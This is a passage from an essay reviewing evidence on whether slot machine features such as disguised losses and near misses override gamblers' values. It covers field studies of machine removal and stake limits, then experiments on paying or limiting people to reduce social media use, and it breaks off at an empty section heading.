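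The group's most careful comparison of the two kinds of game is *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Stange and colleagues, 2017). The researchers recruited 153 people who played slot machines at least once a month from the lobby of a casino in Brantford, Ontario. Each person played 250 spins on a 20-line game and 250 on a 1-line game, in an order that varied between players. The researchers put their simulator inside a real slot machine cabinet and hid a force sensor under the spin button. Both games cost 20 cents a spin and had a payback of 92.4 percent, but they differed in how they returned the money.

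| Result of a 20-cent spin | 20-line game | 1-line game |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing back | 168 spins | 237 spins |
| 1 to 19 cents back (a disguised loss) | 49 spins | 0 spins |
| 21 to 80 cents back | 21 spins | 2 spins |
| $1 or more back | 12 spins | 11 spins |
| Average size of a win | $1.23 | $3.55 |

On either game, a player staked $50 and lost about $3.80. On the 1-line game, she won 13 times, or about once in 19 spins, and the machine was silent on the rest. On the 20-line game, the machine paid something and celebrated on 82 spins, almost one in three, but on 49 of those the payout was smaller than the bet. A designer can therefore make a machine feel far more generous without increasing what it pays out.

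Dixon and colleagues analyzed 136 of the players, mainly because 15 others had hammered the button without paying attention to the results. Earlier experiments had shown that people press harder after larger wins. In this one, players pressed about as hard after disguised losses as after small wins, and harder than after ordinary losses. They pressed harder still only after large wins. The players were experienced gamblers, so the reaction isn't limited to beginners.

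Pressing the button hard shows that a player is aroused, but she could be pleased or annoyed. Dixon's laboratory has also found hard presses after near misses, and attributed them to frustration. Asking players how often they won gives better evidence that they misread disguised losses. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 studies, 11 of which covered disguised losses. Five of those 11 found that players overestimated how often they had won, and in two of the five the error grew with the number of disguised losses.

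The sounds seem to cause part of the mistake. *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* reports that players overestimated their wins more when the machine played winning sounds. In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) instead paired disguised losses with an unpleasant sound, and players' pauses after those spins became more like their pauses after ordinary losses. This is strong evidence about the design itself, because players reacted differently to the same kind of spin when only the sound changed.

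Most players nevertheless like these features. In the Brantford experiment 103 of the 136 players, or 76 percent, preferred the 20-line game, and players enjoyed it slightly more on average. In the 2014 study 94 percent preferred it, but players had bet 20 cents a spin on the 20-line game and only 1 cent on the other, so some may just have preferred bigger bets. Most players in the sound experiment also preferred having the winning sounds. A defender of the industry could fairly say that the 20-line game gives people more fun for the same money. Some of that fun depends on a false belief about how often they are winning, but people enjoy magic tricks too. The preference would count for more if players still had it after a clear explanation of how the game misleads them.

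### Dark flow

Psychologists use "flow" for complete absorption in an activity, such as climbing or playing music. Dixon's group uses "dark flow" for the same absorption at a slot machine, where a player may lose money without noticing the time pass. Dark flow closely resembles what the anthropologist Natasha Schüll calls the machine zone. After each game, the Brantford players rated how well five statements, including "I lost track of time" and "I forgot everything around me", described their experience. Each player's dark flow score was the average of the five ratings.

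Players with worse gambling problems tended to have higher dark flow scores. The correlation was 0.57 for the 20-line game and 0.49 for the 1-line game, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Dark flow on the 20-line game also correlated with symptoms of depression (0.51) and with the expectation that gambling would lift one's mood or relieve stress (0.44). Dixon and colleagues suggest that some depressed people use the machines to stop brooding. If so, the absorption may be an escape they want.

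The correlations can't show whether absorbing games cause gambling problems or people with gambling problems become absorbed more easily. The second explanation must be at least partly true, because the correlation was nearly as strong on the plain game, which had no disguised losses. The researchers also deliberately recruited many problem gamblers (39 of the 136 players), which probably made the correlations larger than they would be among ordinary casino customers.

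Dixon and colleagues set out to test whether the 20-line game was more absorbing than the 1-line game, but they report only how absorption correlated with other measures, not its average level in each game. Players clearly misread disguised losses, but this experiment doesn't establish that these losses cause absorption, so the case against them is incomplete.

Enjoyment had almost no correlation with problem gambling on either game, a less prominent result of the paper that may matter more for the question of values. The players with the worst problems were the most absorbed, but they didn't enjoy themselves any more than the others. If a machine were just giving its heaviest users more of what they liked, one would expect absorption and enjoyment to rise together.

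Scores of this kind depend on what people remember after 250 spins, and someone who has lost track of time may not remember the session accurately. Kruger, Dixon and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect*, tried to measure this trance as it happened by occasionally interrupting 110 gamblers to ask about their thoughts, though the interruptions may break the trance.

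### Near misses

A near miss is a losing outcome that looks close to a winning one, such as two cherries and a lemon on a machine that pays for three cherries. A basketball player can learn roughly how to adjust the next shot from one that hits the rim, but a slot machine player can learn nothing similar from a near miss, because the next spin is independent. In the Ontario study of stop buttons, 16 percent of gamblers held false beliefs about near misses. Barton and colleagues cite an analysis of manufacturers' design documents showing that some machines can produce near misses much more often than chance would.

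The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed in 1953 that near misses make people more likely to keep playing, and noted that "this reinforcement costs the owner of the device nothing". He relied on conditional reinforcement, in which a signal that accompanies a reward becomes rewarding itself. Two cherries appear whenever three cherries do, so the sight of two might become a small reward. Pisklak and colleagues object that later research has undermined this account. A signal generally has to predict a reward to become rewarding, and a near miss doesn't make a win on the next spin any more likely.

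People react to near misses. Barton and colleagues report that skin conductance rose after near misses in 10 of 11 studies, although their detailed results list only 10 studies that measured it, one of which found a rise only after wins. Other measures are less consistent. Of six studies of heart rate, two found that it rose, two that it fell and two that it didn't change. Of three studies of the next bet, one found larger bets, one smaller bets and one no difference. In six of nine studies of emotion, players found near misses less pleasant or less rewarding than other outcomes. Even so, near misses often made people say they wanted to continue.

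Even if near misses make people want to continue gambling, they may not make them continue. Barton and colleagues found three studies in which near misses lengthened a session and three in which they made no difference to how often people gambled. Pisklak and colleagues found serious flaws in two of the positive studies, both of which are cited especially often.

Côté and colleagues (2003) gave people 48 spins on a video machine, with 9 wins and 12 near misses. After that nobody could win, and the group that kept seeing near misses played longer than the group that didn't. However, a near miss had come right before every win in the first 48 spins, so 9 of the 12 near misses had led straight to a win. Players had good reason to think that a near miss meant a 75 percent chance of winning on the next spin, which is not true on a real machine.

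Kassinove and Schare (2001) had people play 50 spins with near misses on 15, 30 or 45 percent of them, then removed both wins and near misses. The 30 percent group played about another 10 spins on average, while the other groups played 6 or 7. Results varied so much within the 30 percent group that a few very persistent players may have raised its average. Attributing the extra play to near misses is also odd, because the game no longer had any by then. When Ghezzi and colleagues tried to reproduce the result in three experiments, the rate of near misses affected persistence in only one, where persistence was highest at 66 percent. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, a paper from 2026, nevertheless cites the advantage of 30 percent as an established result.

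Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests, starting with eight pigeons. The birds pecked a key to light up three circles, and three red circles meant food. After fifteen sessions in which one peck in five produced food, the food stopped. In one condition, the researchers replaced the winning pattern with a near miss, in which the first two circles were red. In the other, they used a "far miss", in which the last two were red, so the bird could see from the first circle that it had lost. The pigeons pecked an average of 613 times with near misses and 784 times with far misses. In a second version, which marked losing circles in blue, the averages were 678 and 573. Neither difference was statistically significant, and they were in opposite directions.

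The human version began with 296 psychology students, who paid 5 cents a play and won 40 cents one time in five. The 178 who played more than 300 times then entered a phase with no wins. Those who saw extra near misses didn't persist significantly longer than those who saw extra far misses. This is rather weak evidence that near misses have no effect, because the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if miss type made no difference as if it did. Unlike a casino game, the game also returned 160 percent of stakes on average until the wins stopped.

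A further experiment cast doubt on the method itself. Pisklak and colleagues taught eight new pigeons that a colored circle meant food was coming, and the birds learned to peck at the circle. When the food stopped, the pigeons that saw the circle 80 percent of the time didn't keep working longer than those that saw it 20 percent of the time. So even a signal that had predicted food didn't prolong responding in this kind of test. That weakens both the famous positive studies, which used similar tests, and the negative results from pigeons and students. In a University of Alberta statement, *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling*, Pisklak called for other researchers to repeat the work, particularly with problem gamblers, and added that casinos have plenty of other ways to keep people playing.

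Later experiments have mostly confirmed that near misses increase the urge to continue, but they haven't settled whether people act on it. Palmer (2022), in *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling*, found that after near misses, people felt more motivated to continue, played faster and bet more on the next spin than after other losses. This is the best recent evidence that near misses change what players do, although faster play and bigger bets don't necessarily mean a longer session. Palmer's participants also found near misses more pleasant than other losses, whereas most earlier studies found the opposite. Stange and Dixon (2020) tested scratch cards and found a stronger urge to gamble after near misses but no difference in how many people bought more cards, according to the replication record in FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing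 Behaviour*.

In *Trait self-responsibility modulates neural responses to near-miss loss*, Jin and Yin (2026) had 30 students try to stop a fast pointer on a wheel, without telling them that the results were fixed in advance. The students rated their urge to keep playing roughly one point higher on a seven-point scale after near misses than after clear losses. But they all played 384 rounds, so the experiment couldn't show whether the urge would have kept anyone playing.

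Part of a slot machine's pull may depend on what players take a near miss to mean. Grant and Provost (2025), in *Derived Relations and Attentional Bias for Near-Misses in Slot Machines*, trained 12 recreational gamblers to connect near misses with the word "loss" and another 12 to connect them with "almost". An eye tracker recorded how often they looked toward the symbol that had just missed the line. Out of 36 near misses, the "loss" group's average fell from about 11 looks to 6 after training, while the "almost" group's rose from 10 to 14. They played with virtual credits, and nobody tested whether the training made them stop sooner. Even so, a reaction that changes after brief training in word associations doesn't look much like an irresistible compulsion, at least in people who gamble only occasionally.

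### From absorption to compulsion

The Brantford experiment couldn't test for designed compulsion, because everyone had to play 250 spins of each game. In *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product structural characteristic?* (2025), Newall, Hayes and colleagues let people stop playing. They gave 990 British online slot players a £5 bonus, which each person could keep or gamble at 30 pence a spin. Anyone who played all 100 spins would lose the whole bonus. People offered four visual themes didn't play longer than people offered one.

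The players' general restraint is more informative. Although 30 of the 100 possible spins were disguised losses, 26 percent of participants never played, the average was 18 spins, and only ten people lost everything. Experienced players can evidently sit down at a slot game and walk away. But the researchers had excluded people with high problem gambling scores for their protection, which left out those most likely to have trouble stopping. They had also followed British rules by making each spin last at least 2.5 seconds and by giving disguised losses different sounds from real wins, which removed much of the disguise.

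Newall and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 40,000 online casino players, in which eight design features explained only 7.7 percent of the variation in how many bets people placed. This suggests that differences between players matter much more than differences between games. The result is little evidence of what would happen if a feature were removed from every game, because a feature that all games share can't explain why some people play more than others.

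Researchers can also look for compulsion by asking whether play becomes a habit in the strict sense, meaning an action that a cue sets off whether or not the person still wants the result. A machine that created such a habit would come close to overriding the person's values. The standard test is to train people to do something for a reward, make the reward worthless, and see whether they carry on. In *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?*, van Timmeren and Clark (2026) found no study that had used this test on people diagnosed with gambling disorder.

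Six studies used a choice game designed to separate planning from repeating whichever choice was last rewarded. In three of them, people with gambling problems planned less than other people. Planning less isn't the same as having stronger habits, for which the studies gave only limited support. Two of the six tested people in a real or virtual casino. The researchers expected more habitual choices there, but people planned more than they did in a café.

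Other evidence fits Bernheim and Rangel's idea that cues can trigger a choice. Van Timmeren and Clark describe an experiment in which 30 people with gambling disorder and 30 without decided whether to accept bets on a coin flip. Those with the disorder accepted more bets when the background showed gambling scenes. This shows that a cue can change a decision, but the participants might have endorsed their decisions afterward.

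A 2022 study by Ferrari and colleagues, also covered in van Timmeren and Clark's review, is the closest anyone has come to observing a slot habit form. Sixty students who had never played slot machines made three visits, about a week apart, and played 200 spins on a realistic machine each time. As they gained experience, they played faster and changed their bets less often. Both changes are typical of a forming habit, but people also become faster and more consistent at typing or chess without losing the ability to stop. Three visits are far too few to show a lasting change in what someone cares about, and the researchers did not measure players' values before and after any of these experiments, or ask players whether they approved of their own wish to play.

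The missing habit test would also be hard to interpret. An experimenter could tell players their credits were now worthless and see who kept spinning. But van Timmeren and Clark point out that people also gamble for excitement or relief from distress, which come from placing the bet whether or not it wins. Someone who kept playing for worthless credits might be acting out of habit or might never have been playing for the money.

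## Field studies of machine gambling and of its restriction

Some heavy gamblers say they do not play for the money. The anthropologist Natasha Schüll heard this repeatedly during fifteen years of field research in Las Vegas, the basis of her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). She interviewed hundreds of gambling addicts and game designers, and worked for a time in a treatment program. Her interviews cover people who can't stop gambling, whom experiments often leave out. The interviews can't show what these people would have done without the machines. However, several governments have removed machines or changed the rules for them, and researchers have measured what players did next.

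### Playing to keep playing

MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction* describes Mollie, a mother and hotel worker who spent her paychecks on two-day video poker binges and cashed in her life insurance for more money to play. She told Schüll that she played "to stay in that machine zone where nothing else matters", not to win. In the machine zone, worries, other people and even awareness of one's body fade away. Another gambler was irritated when she won, because she had to wait while the machine counted up the jackpot. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an anonymous review of Schüll's book, tells of Sharon, who spent four days at a casino trying to lose everything she had. When she went home to sleep, she found three nickels in her bedroom and drove back to lose those too.

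Deception by the machines doesn't easily explain why such players keep playing. Schüll met nobody who claimed to have a winning system. Disguised losses may mislead people about how often they win, but that mistake won't keep a player in her seat if she doesn't care about winning. If disguised losses matter to her, it is probably because frequent small payouts make her money last longer and keep the rhythm of play going.

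In *Risk&Regulation* (2013), Schüll describes "dribble-feed" games, which take money slowly and return frequent small wins. One designer told her that the best customers were not interested in entertainment: "They want to be totally absorbed, get into a rhythm." The industry calls this kind of play "time on device", and a panel at its 2005 trade show was titled "Build a Better Mousetrap". Schüll doesn't think that designers set out to addict anyone, though designed compulsion doesn't require a wish to harm. In her account, they talk about profits and avoid thinking about the consequences.

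Mollie gets what she wants from the machine, at least while she is playing, but she may not endorse wanting it. One of Schüll's gamblers called the machine "a vacuum cleaner that sucks the life out of me". Wardle, Degenhardt and colleagues (2024) collected similar testimony from several countries in *The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling*. Margaret, an American, closely resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. She remembers walking around a casino saying that she hated it there, and not leaving.

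David, from Britain, says that as a young man he had a list on his wall of a hundred things he wanted to achieve before he was thirty, and that one day he ripped it down because he just wanted to gamble. He seems to have lost the ambitions themselves, which is much closer to a change in values than anything in the laboratory studies. But he doesn't say whether he played machines. He also tells the story as a loss, so his old ambitions must have survived or come back.

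Interviews like these can establish that a way of playing exists and what people want from it, but not how common it is. Schüll was looking for people in trouble, and regular players who are content to go home after an hour are unlikely to be in a treatment program. People who have been through treatment or Gamblers Anonymous have also learned to tell their lives as a story of compulsion. Mollie might have found another way to shut out the world if Las Vegas had had no machines.

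### Who pays

Gambling disorder affects perhaps 1 to 2 percent of Americans, but Schüll cites government-commissioned studies in the United States, Canada and Australia in which problem gamblers account for 30 to 60 percent of machine revenue. The range is wide partly because such estimates usually rely on what people say they spend. In *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, Forrest and McHale (2024) describe a study in which researchers asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site how much they had won or lost there in the past thirty days. Only 4.1 percent came within 10 percent of the true figure.

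Forrest and McHale instead used a year of records, to June 2019, from about 139,000 accounts at seven British online operators. When they ranked slots players by how much they had staked, the top 1 percent supplied 41 percent of slots revenue and the top 5 percent supplied 70 percent. Everyone in the top 1 percent had staked at least £89,000 in the year. Operators kept an average of 4.2 percent of stakes on slots, casino games and bingo, so a player who staked £89,000 would have lost around £3,750 at that rate. The median British household then had £29,400 a year to spend. Many people would find such a loss ruinous, but some could afford it easily. The records don't show which players could afford their losses, who was a problem gambler, or what anyone lost on other sites.

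Revenue from other gambling products is also concentrated among a few customers. The top 1 percent of people betting on horses and dogs supplied 52 percent of the revenue from those bets. Gambling revenue as a whole appears more concentrated than that of ordinary businesses. The top fifth of gambling customers supplied 89 percent of the operators' revenue, compared with an average of 67 percent in a study of 339 American companies. These figures are good evidence about operators' incentives, since a company that helped its heaviest players to cut down would lose much of its income. But they are poor evidence about whether gambling corrupts players' values, because a business can also depend on a few enthusiasts who are glad to spend the money.

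### What disorder rates can show

Wardle and colleagues also compared products. They reviewed population surveys covering 380 samples from 68 countries and estimated how many of the adults who had used each product in the past year had problem gambling or gambling disorder.

| Product used in the past year | Adult users with problem gambling or gambling disorder |
|---|---|
| Online casino games or slots | 15.8% |
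| Casino gambling | 10.0% |
| Sports betting | 8.9% |
| Gambling machines | 8.1% |
| Betting on races | 5.9% |
| Bingo | 5.0% |
| Scratch cards | 2.6% |
| Lottery or raffle tickets | 2.0% |

Online slots and casino games have the highest rate, although the estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 11 to 22 percent. The rate for ordinary gambling machines is not clearly higher than the rate for sports betting. The rows overlap, since someone who plays machines in casinos and buys lottery tickets is counted in all three.

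Even the rate for online slots doesn't show that slots cause the disorder. Suppose a town has 50 people who would develop the disorder with any form of gambling, and 40 of them prefer online slots. If 210 people without the disorder also play online slots, the rate among players is 16 percent, but closing the slots sites would only send the 40 to other forms of gambling. Forrest and McHale point out that this could explain high rates among online gamblers. They cite a rare study that tried to correct for it and found online play safer than offline play, though they think the result needs confirming.

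The figures on how often people play are more suggestive. In the Australian state of Victoria in 2018, according to *Gambling in Victoria*, 12.5 percent of people who had played machines in the past year were moderate-risk or problem gamblers, and among weekly players the figure was 46.5 percent. For lotto, the corresponding figures were 4.6 and 6.4 percent. Weekly play is therefore much more closely associated with gambling problems for machines than for lotto, but people may play machines every week because they already have a gambling problem.

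Schüll also cites the psychiatrist Robert Breen, who found that regular players of video slots became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half years for people who played cards or bet on sports. This finding is harder to dismiss because everyone compared became addicted to some form of gambling. However, the people who chose machines might have been more desperate for an escape to begin with.

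### Norway removes its slot machines

Taking machines away from everybody, prone to addiction or not, provides a better test. In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines, many of them in grocery stores, shopping centers and bus stations. The government stopped them from taking banknotes in July 2006 and, after winning a long court case against the private operators, removed them at the end of June 2007. Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021), in *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, tracked the results through telephone surveys of about 28,000 people. The table gives their statistical model's estimates of the average share of people who had gambled in each way during the past year.

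| Form of gambling | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Slot machines, or the terminals that replaced them | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Games in bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online slots, bingo and similar games | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

Participation in machine gambling inevitably fell, by 17 percentage points, but participation in the three likeliest substitutes rose surprisingly little, by about 2 points in total.

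The shift to other games was somewhat larger in money than in people. Slot machines took 45 percent of Norwegian gambling revenue in 2005, when the total was 11.7 billion kroner. If that revenue had disappeared and nothing else had changed, about 6.4 billion would have remained, but the total in 2008 was 7.9 billion. So a little over a quarter of the machines' revenue may have gone to other games, or less if those games would have grown anyway.

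Calls to the national helpline for problem gamblers fell from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008. This drop of nearly 70 percent was about twice the drop in revenue. In surveys, the share of people at moderate or higher risk of gambling problems also fell, from 5.5 percent in 2005 to 3.6 percent in 2008, though the surveys used different methods.

This is the strongest evidence so far that machines cause problems people would not otherwise have had, but it has weaknesses. Engebø and colleagues had no comparison country, and gambling also became less common in Sweden and Denmark over a similar period. Few of the people the pollsters tried to reach took part. Two studies that followed the same people over time partly address these weaknesses. One found less gambling and fewer problems among 1,293 former slot machine players interviewed before and after the removal. The other found that half of the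 frequent players cut down or stopped.

Casual players may stop gambling when machines are removed simply because it has become less convenient, so their stopping is weak evidence about their values. The fall in helpline calls is more informative, because someone who calls a helpline has usually decided that something is wrong. If many such people no longer needed to call once the machines had left the grocery store, the machines had probably been overriding their priorities rather than replacing them. The addicts in Becker and Murphy's model would have been more likely to look for a substitute.

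### Banknotes, stakes and speed

Removing a gambling machine removes all its features at once, so it is easier to tell whether particular features matter when the machines stay and the rules change. Norway, for example, banned the use of banknotes in its machines. Afterwards, teenagers gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, a review of such measures, reports that the share of teenagers gambling at least 80 times a year fell about three times as much as the share gambling at least 20 times. Players who have to feed in coins get many more small chances to stop, and the heaviest players apparently benefited most from these.

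Australia's Northern Territory did the reverse. Until 2013, machines in its pubs and clubs took only one-dollar coins, up to a total of $250. The government then allowed notes and raised the limit to $1,000. Stevens and Livingstone (2019), in *Evaluating changes in electronic gambling machine policy on user losses*, compared these machines with those in the territory's two casinos, which had always taken notes. After adjusting for inflation, they found that losses in pubs and clubs rose 47 percent, from $65 million in 2013 to $96 million in 2017, while losses on casino machines fell from $80 million to $74 million. Even if all the gambling losses that disappeared from the casinos had moved to pubs and clubs, they would explain only about a fifth of the increase there.

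The government also allowed more machines in pubs and clubs from 2015, which makes the later figures harder to interpret, but losses had already reached $85 million before many of the new machines arrived. Stevens and Livingstone could not tell who was losing the money. Some of it may have come from people who had always wanted to play with banknotes and were happy that they now could.

One of the biggest falls in machine losses came from the territory's 2010 ban on indoor smoking. Losses per machine in its larger pubs dropped from about $73,000 a year to $57,000. Some smokers may have stayed at home. But a player who has to go outside for a cigarette also has to leave the machine, which gives her a moment to consider whether to go back, using what Kleinberg and colleagues call the reflective system.

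Slowing the machines down has been less successful. In an Australian trial described in *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling*, slower spins made little difference to how long people played or how much they lost, whereas people on machines with a maximum bet of $1 played for less time and lost less. The trial included too few problem gamblers to judge the effect on them, and its players knew that researchers were watching. Another experiment, in hotels and clubs around Sydney, found that lengthening each game from three seconds to five had no effect on people's intention to continue. Schüll also opposes slower machines, arguing that people might just sit there longer with the same money. Wardle and colleagues, however, conclude from earlier reviews that limits on speed work if they are large enough.

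Britain made a much larger cut to stakes in April 2019, when it lowered the maximum on fixed-odds betting terminals from £100 to £2. These were touch-screen machines in betting shops, best known for roulette. At one spin every 20 seconds, the most a player could stake in an hour fell from £18,000 to £360. But the same terminals also offered slot games at £2 every 2.5 seconds, so a player could switch to a faster game. The pandemic closed the shops less than a year later, so a simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable.

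In 2025 Britain capped online slots at £5 a spin, or £2 for players under 25, and limited other online casino games to one game every five seconds. At the existing minimum of 2.5 seconds a spin, a player aged 25 or over can still stake £7,200 on slots in an hour and, if the operator's margin is 4.2 percent, would lose about £300 on average. The cap prevents the most extreme losses, but players can still lose heavily in one night.

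### When players go elsewhere

Some restrictions have failed. South Australia reduced the number of machines that venues could have, and its gambling revenue went up. Most gamblers noticed the reduction, but only a minority said they gambled less. This isn't very surprising, since a gambler needs only one free machine to play.

In Italy, the government cut the number of one type of gambling machine by 35 percent between 2016 and 2019, but the number of a second, more addictive type then rose by 7 percent, according to *Addressing gambling harms by reducing the supply of electronic gambling machines*. Finland had better results. *Availability restrictions and mandatory precommitment in land-based gambling* estimates that total gambling revenue, on an index that started at 100, fell by 15 points when Finland shut its machines during the pandemic, and that a lower monthly loss limit for fast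 online games was associated with a fall of 10 points. These estimates combine online and offline sales, so players did not simply switch to playing the games the paper covers at home. But the pandemic changed much besides access to machines, so the closure may not account for the whole 15-point fall.

Substituting other gambling for machines is probably easier now than in 2007, when Norway removed its machines, so a country that removed them today might benefit less. Few people could gamble on a phone then. Between 2015 and 2019, the share of Norwegian gamblers who used a mobile phone to gamble rose from 17 to 49 percent, and the share of the population at moderate risk or worse went back up to 4.5 percent. *Gambling in Australia 2025* (2025) found that people there were playing more machine games online despite legal restrictions. Slightly fewer Australians gambled than before, but the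 share who gambled in a risky way rose from 13.7 to 19.4 percent in one year.

### The industry's account

The American Gaming Association, the industry's lobby group, has said of problem gamblers that "the problem is not in the products they abuse, but within the individuals". On this view, gambling is harmless fun for nearly everyone, about 1 percent of the population has a disorder, and restrictions punish the responsible majority for the failings of a few. Casinos can, on the same view, help those few with information, counseling and optional spending limits, measures that one designer described to Schüll as "seatbelts that you can refuse to wear".

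The industry's account is partly correct. Wardle and colleagues estimate that more than nine in ten people who play gambling machines don't have a gambling problem. In 2010 Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, estimated that the benefits of gambling, including tax revenue and recreational players' enjoyment, were worth at least 12.1 billion Australian dollars, while the social costs of problem gambling were at least 4.7 billion. Later estimates of the costs are higher because they count harm to a wider group of people.

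Wardle and colleagues reply that the 1 percent figure is misleading because it includes everyone who never gambles. They also argue that rules on machines restrict what companies may sell and seldom forbid players anything. This somewhat understates the effect on players, since a person who enjoyed betting £100 on a terminal can no longer do it. But limits on heavy play have very little effect on light players. In Forrest and McHale's data, the 50 percent of customers who staked least supplied only about 0.5 percent of revenue.

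Neither side is neutral. The association funds research into the causes of addiction, and Wardle and colleagues openly argue for putting public health ahead of revenue. Livingstone, who co-wrote the Northern Territory study, is a member of their commission.

If the problem lay entirely within individuals, people who lost access to one machine would take their problem to another product, and changing how machines accept money would hardly matter. Norway's experience is evidence against the first prediction, and the Northern Territory's is evidence against the second. Individuals still differ, and most Norwegians had the machines in their grocery stores for years without coming to harm.

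### Did anyone want the machines back?

Players should resent losing the machines if they were content with their gambling, and feel relieved if they had been trying to quit. Engebø and colleagues' surveys asked Norwegians which games they had played but not whether they missed the old machines, so they give only indirect evidence of whether players endorsed their gambling.

Norway introduced replacement terminals, mainly from 2009. There were about a fifth as many as there had been old machines, and players had to use a personal card that enforced a maximum loss. About 1.5 percent of people used the new terminals in a year, compared with nearly 19 percent who had played the old machines. More former players might have tried them if they had longed to return, but the terminals were harder to find and probably less exciting. The low uptake could therefore reflect indifference to a duller product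 as easily as relief that the old machines had gone.

Norway's state gambling company began offering online slots and similar games in 2014, and required every player to set a loss limit. Participation in such games more than tripled, while the share of people using foreign sites hardly changed, even though foreign companies were advertising heavily on Norwegian television. The share of women among players on the foreign sites fell, and Engebø and colleagues suggest that some women moved to the Norwegian site because they preferred its protections. Any who did accepted a limit they could have avoided, though they may only have wanted a company they trusted to pay out.

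## Experiments that limit, pay for or remove social media use

Norway's loss limit was built into the gambling site, but social media researchers have offered people optional time limits. They have also paid people to spend less time on their phones or to leave a platform for weeks. The results show fairly clearly that many adults reject part of their own use. It is much less clear which features of a feed, if any, are responsible.

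### Feeds and slot machines, feature by feature

Critics often compare phones to slot machines. The comparison works well for some features and badly for others.

| Feature | Slot machine | Social media feed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable reward | A random number generator decides each payout | The next post may be dull or delightful, and users can't tell how many likes their own posts will get |
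| Stopping point | None until the money runs out | None, because infinite scroll keeps loading more posts |
| Speed | A new bet every few seconds | A new item with every swipe |
| Starting the next round | The player usually presses a button | Autoplay can start the next video by itself |
| Calling people back | A machine in a bar has no way to do this | Notifications reach users wherever they are |
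| Price of continuing | Money | Time |
| Tailoring | The odds don't depend on who is playing | Software picks items for each user |

In some ways a feed should be harder to leave than a slot machine. People have it with them in bed, the next video starts without them doing anything, and they never have to stop because they've run out of money. But a slot machine is designed to pay back less than players stake, while a feed can be worth more to people than the time they spend on it, because software that learns what someone likes will often find things they are glad to have seen.

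In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) liken social media to gambling apps because both are available at all hours and companies refine both through A/B testing, showing different versions to different users and comparing the results. They also draw a useful distinction between two kinds of feature that increase use. A feature is addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, even though they use it in the moment, and merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time.

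If an experiment switched off autoplay, infinite scroll or notifications and people spent less time on the app, it would show that the feature prolongs use. That would leave the main question open, because a good plot also prolongs reading. The researchers would also need to find out whether people wanted the feature off when they chose a day in advance. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on this point.

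Likes are the part of social media that most resembles a gambling machine's payout. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people respond to likes as laboratory animals respond to food. A rat presses a lever faster when the average rate of food has been higher, because it then misses more food with each pause. The researchers looked for the same pattern in more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. For about 70 percent of the Instagram users, a model in which people learn from likes fit the timing of their posts better than a model without learning. When likes had been plentiful, Instagram users posted again about 18 percent sooner, a difference of roughly eight hours.

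That pattern could have had other causes, so Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment. They let 176 people post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. Each post received between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited about 11 percent longer between posts when likes were scarcer.

Likes do seem to make people post more often, but that falls far short of compulsion. The number of likes was unpredictable in both halves of the experiment, so it tested the size of the reward, not its unpredictability. Users of the gardening forum responded to likes about as strongly as Instagram users did, yet few people worry about gardening forums. Posting also differs from scrolling, which earns no likes. Lindström and colleagues say that their data do not directly show whether heavy use is addictive.

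### A payment and an optional limit

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), the research behind the policy brief, examined whether people reject some of their own use. In spring 2020, the researchers recruited American adults under 65 through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an Android app called Phone Dashboard, which checked every five seconds which app was on the screen. Of 18,589 eligible people, 8,514 agreed to take part, and 1,933 remained in the final analysis. The researchers tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They call these together social media, although browsers accounted for 44 of the average 153 minutes a day and TikTok is not on the list.

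The researchers randomly assigned two treatments independently, so some people received both and some neither. In one, a quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps during a three-week period. They learned about the offer three weeks before the period began.

The other treatment let 60 percent of participants set time limits for any app on their phone. Setting a limit was optional and unpaid. A new limit took effect the next day, and the app closed when the time ran out. Some people could extend the limit immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all.

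The payment had a large effect, part of which outlasted it.

| Three-week period | Daily use, compared with people who had no payment |
|---|---|
| After the announcement, before the payment | 5 minutes less |
| During the payment | 56 minutes less |
| First three weeks afterward | 19 minutes less |
| Next three weeks | 12 minutes less |

The lasting effect is evidence of habit, in the broad sense that includes Becker and Murphy's joggers. Without a habit, use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped. But a 12-minute difference does not show that anyone's values changed, and most of the old behavior returned within weeks.

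The optional limits, which are a commitment device, provide evidence of a self-control problem. Over twelve weeks, people who could set them spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the six apps, a fall of 16 percent.

Announcing the payment in advance also tested whether people plan around their habits, as addicts do in Becker and Murphy's theory. Scrolling less in the weeks before the payment would have made it easier for participants to cut down once they were paid to. They understood habit well enough to predict, quite accurately, that they would still be using less after the payment ended. Yet they prepared for the payment only about 12 percent as much as fully forward-looking people would in the researchers' model.

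### How much use is due to self-control problems

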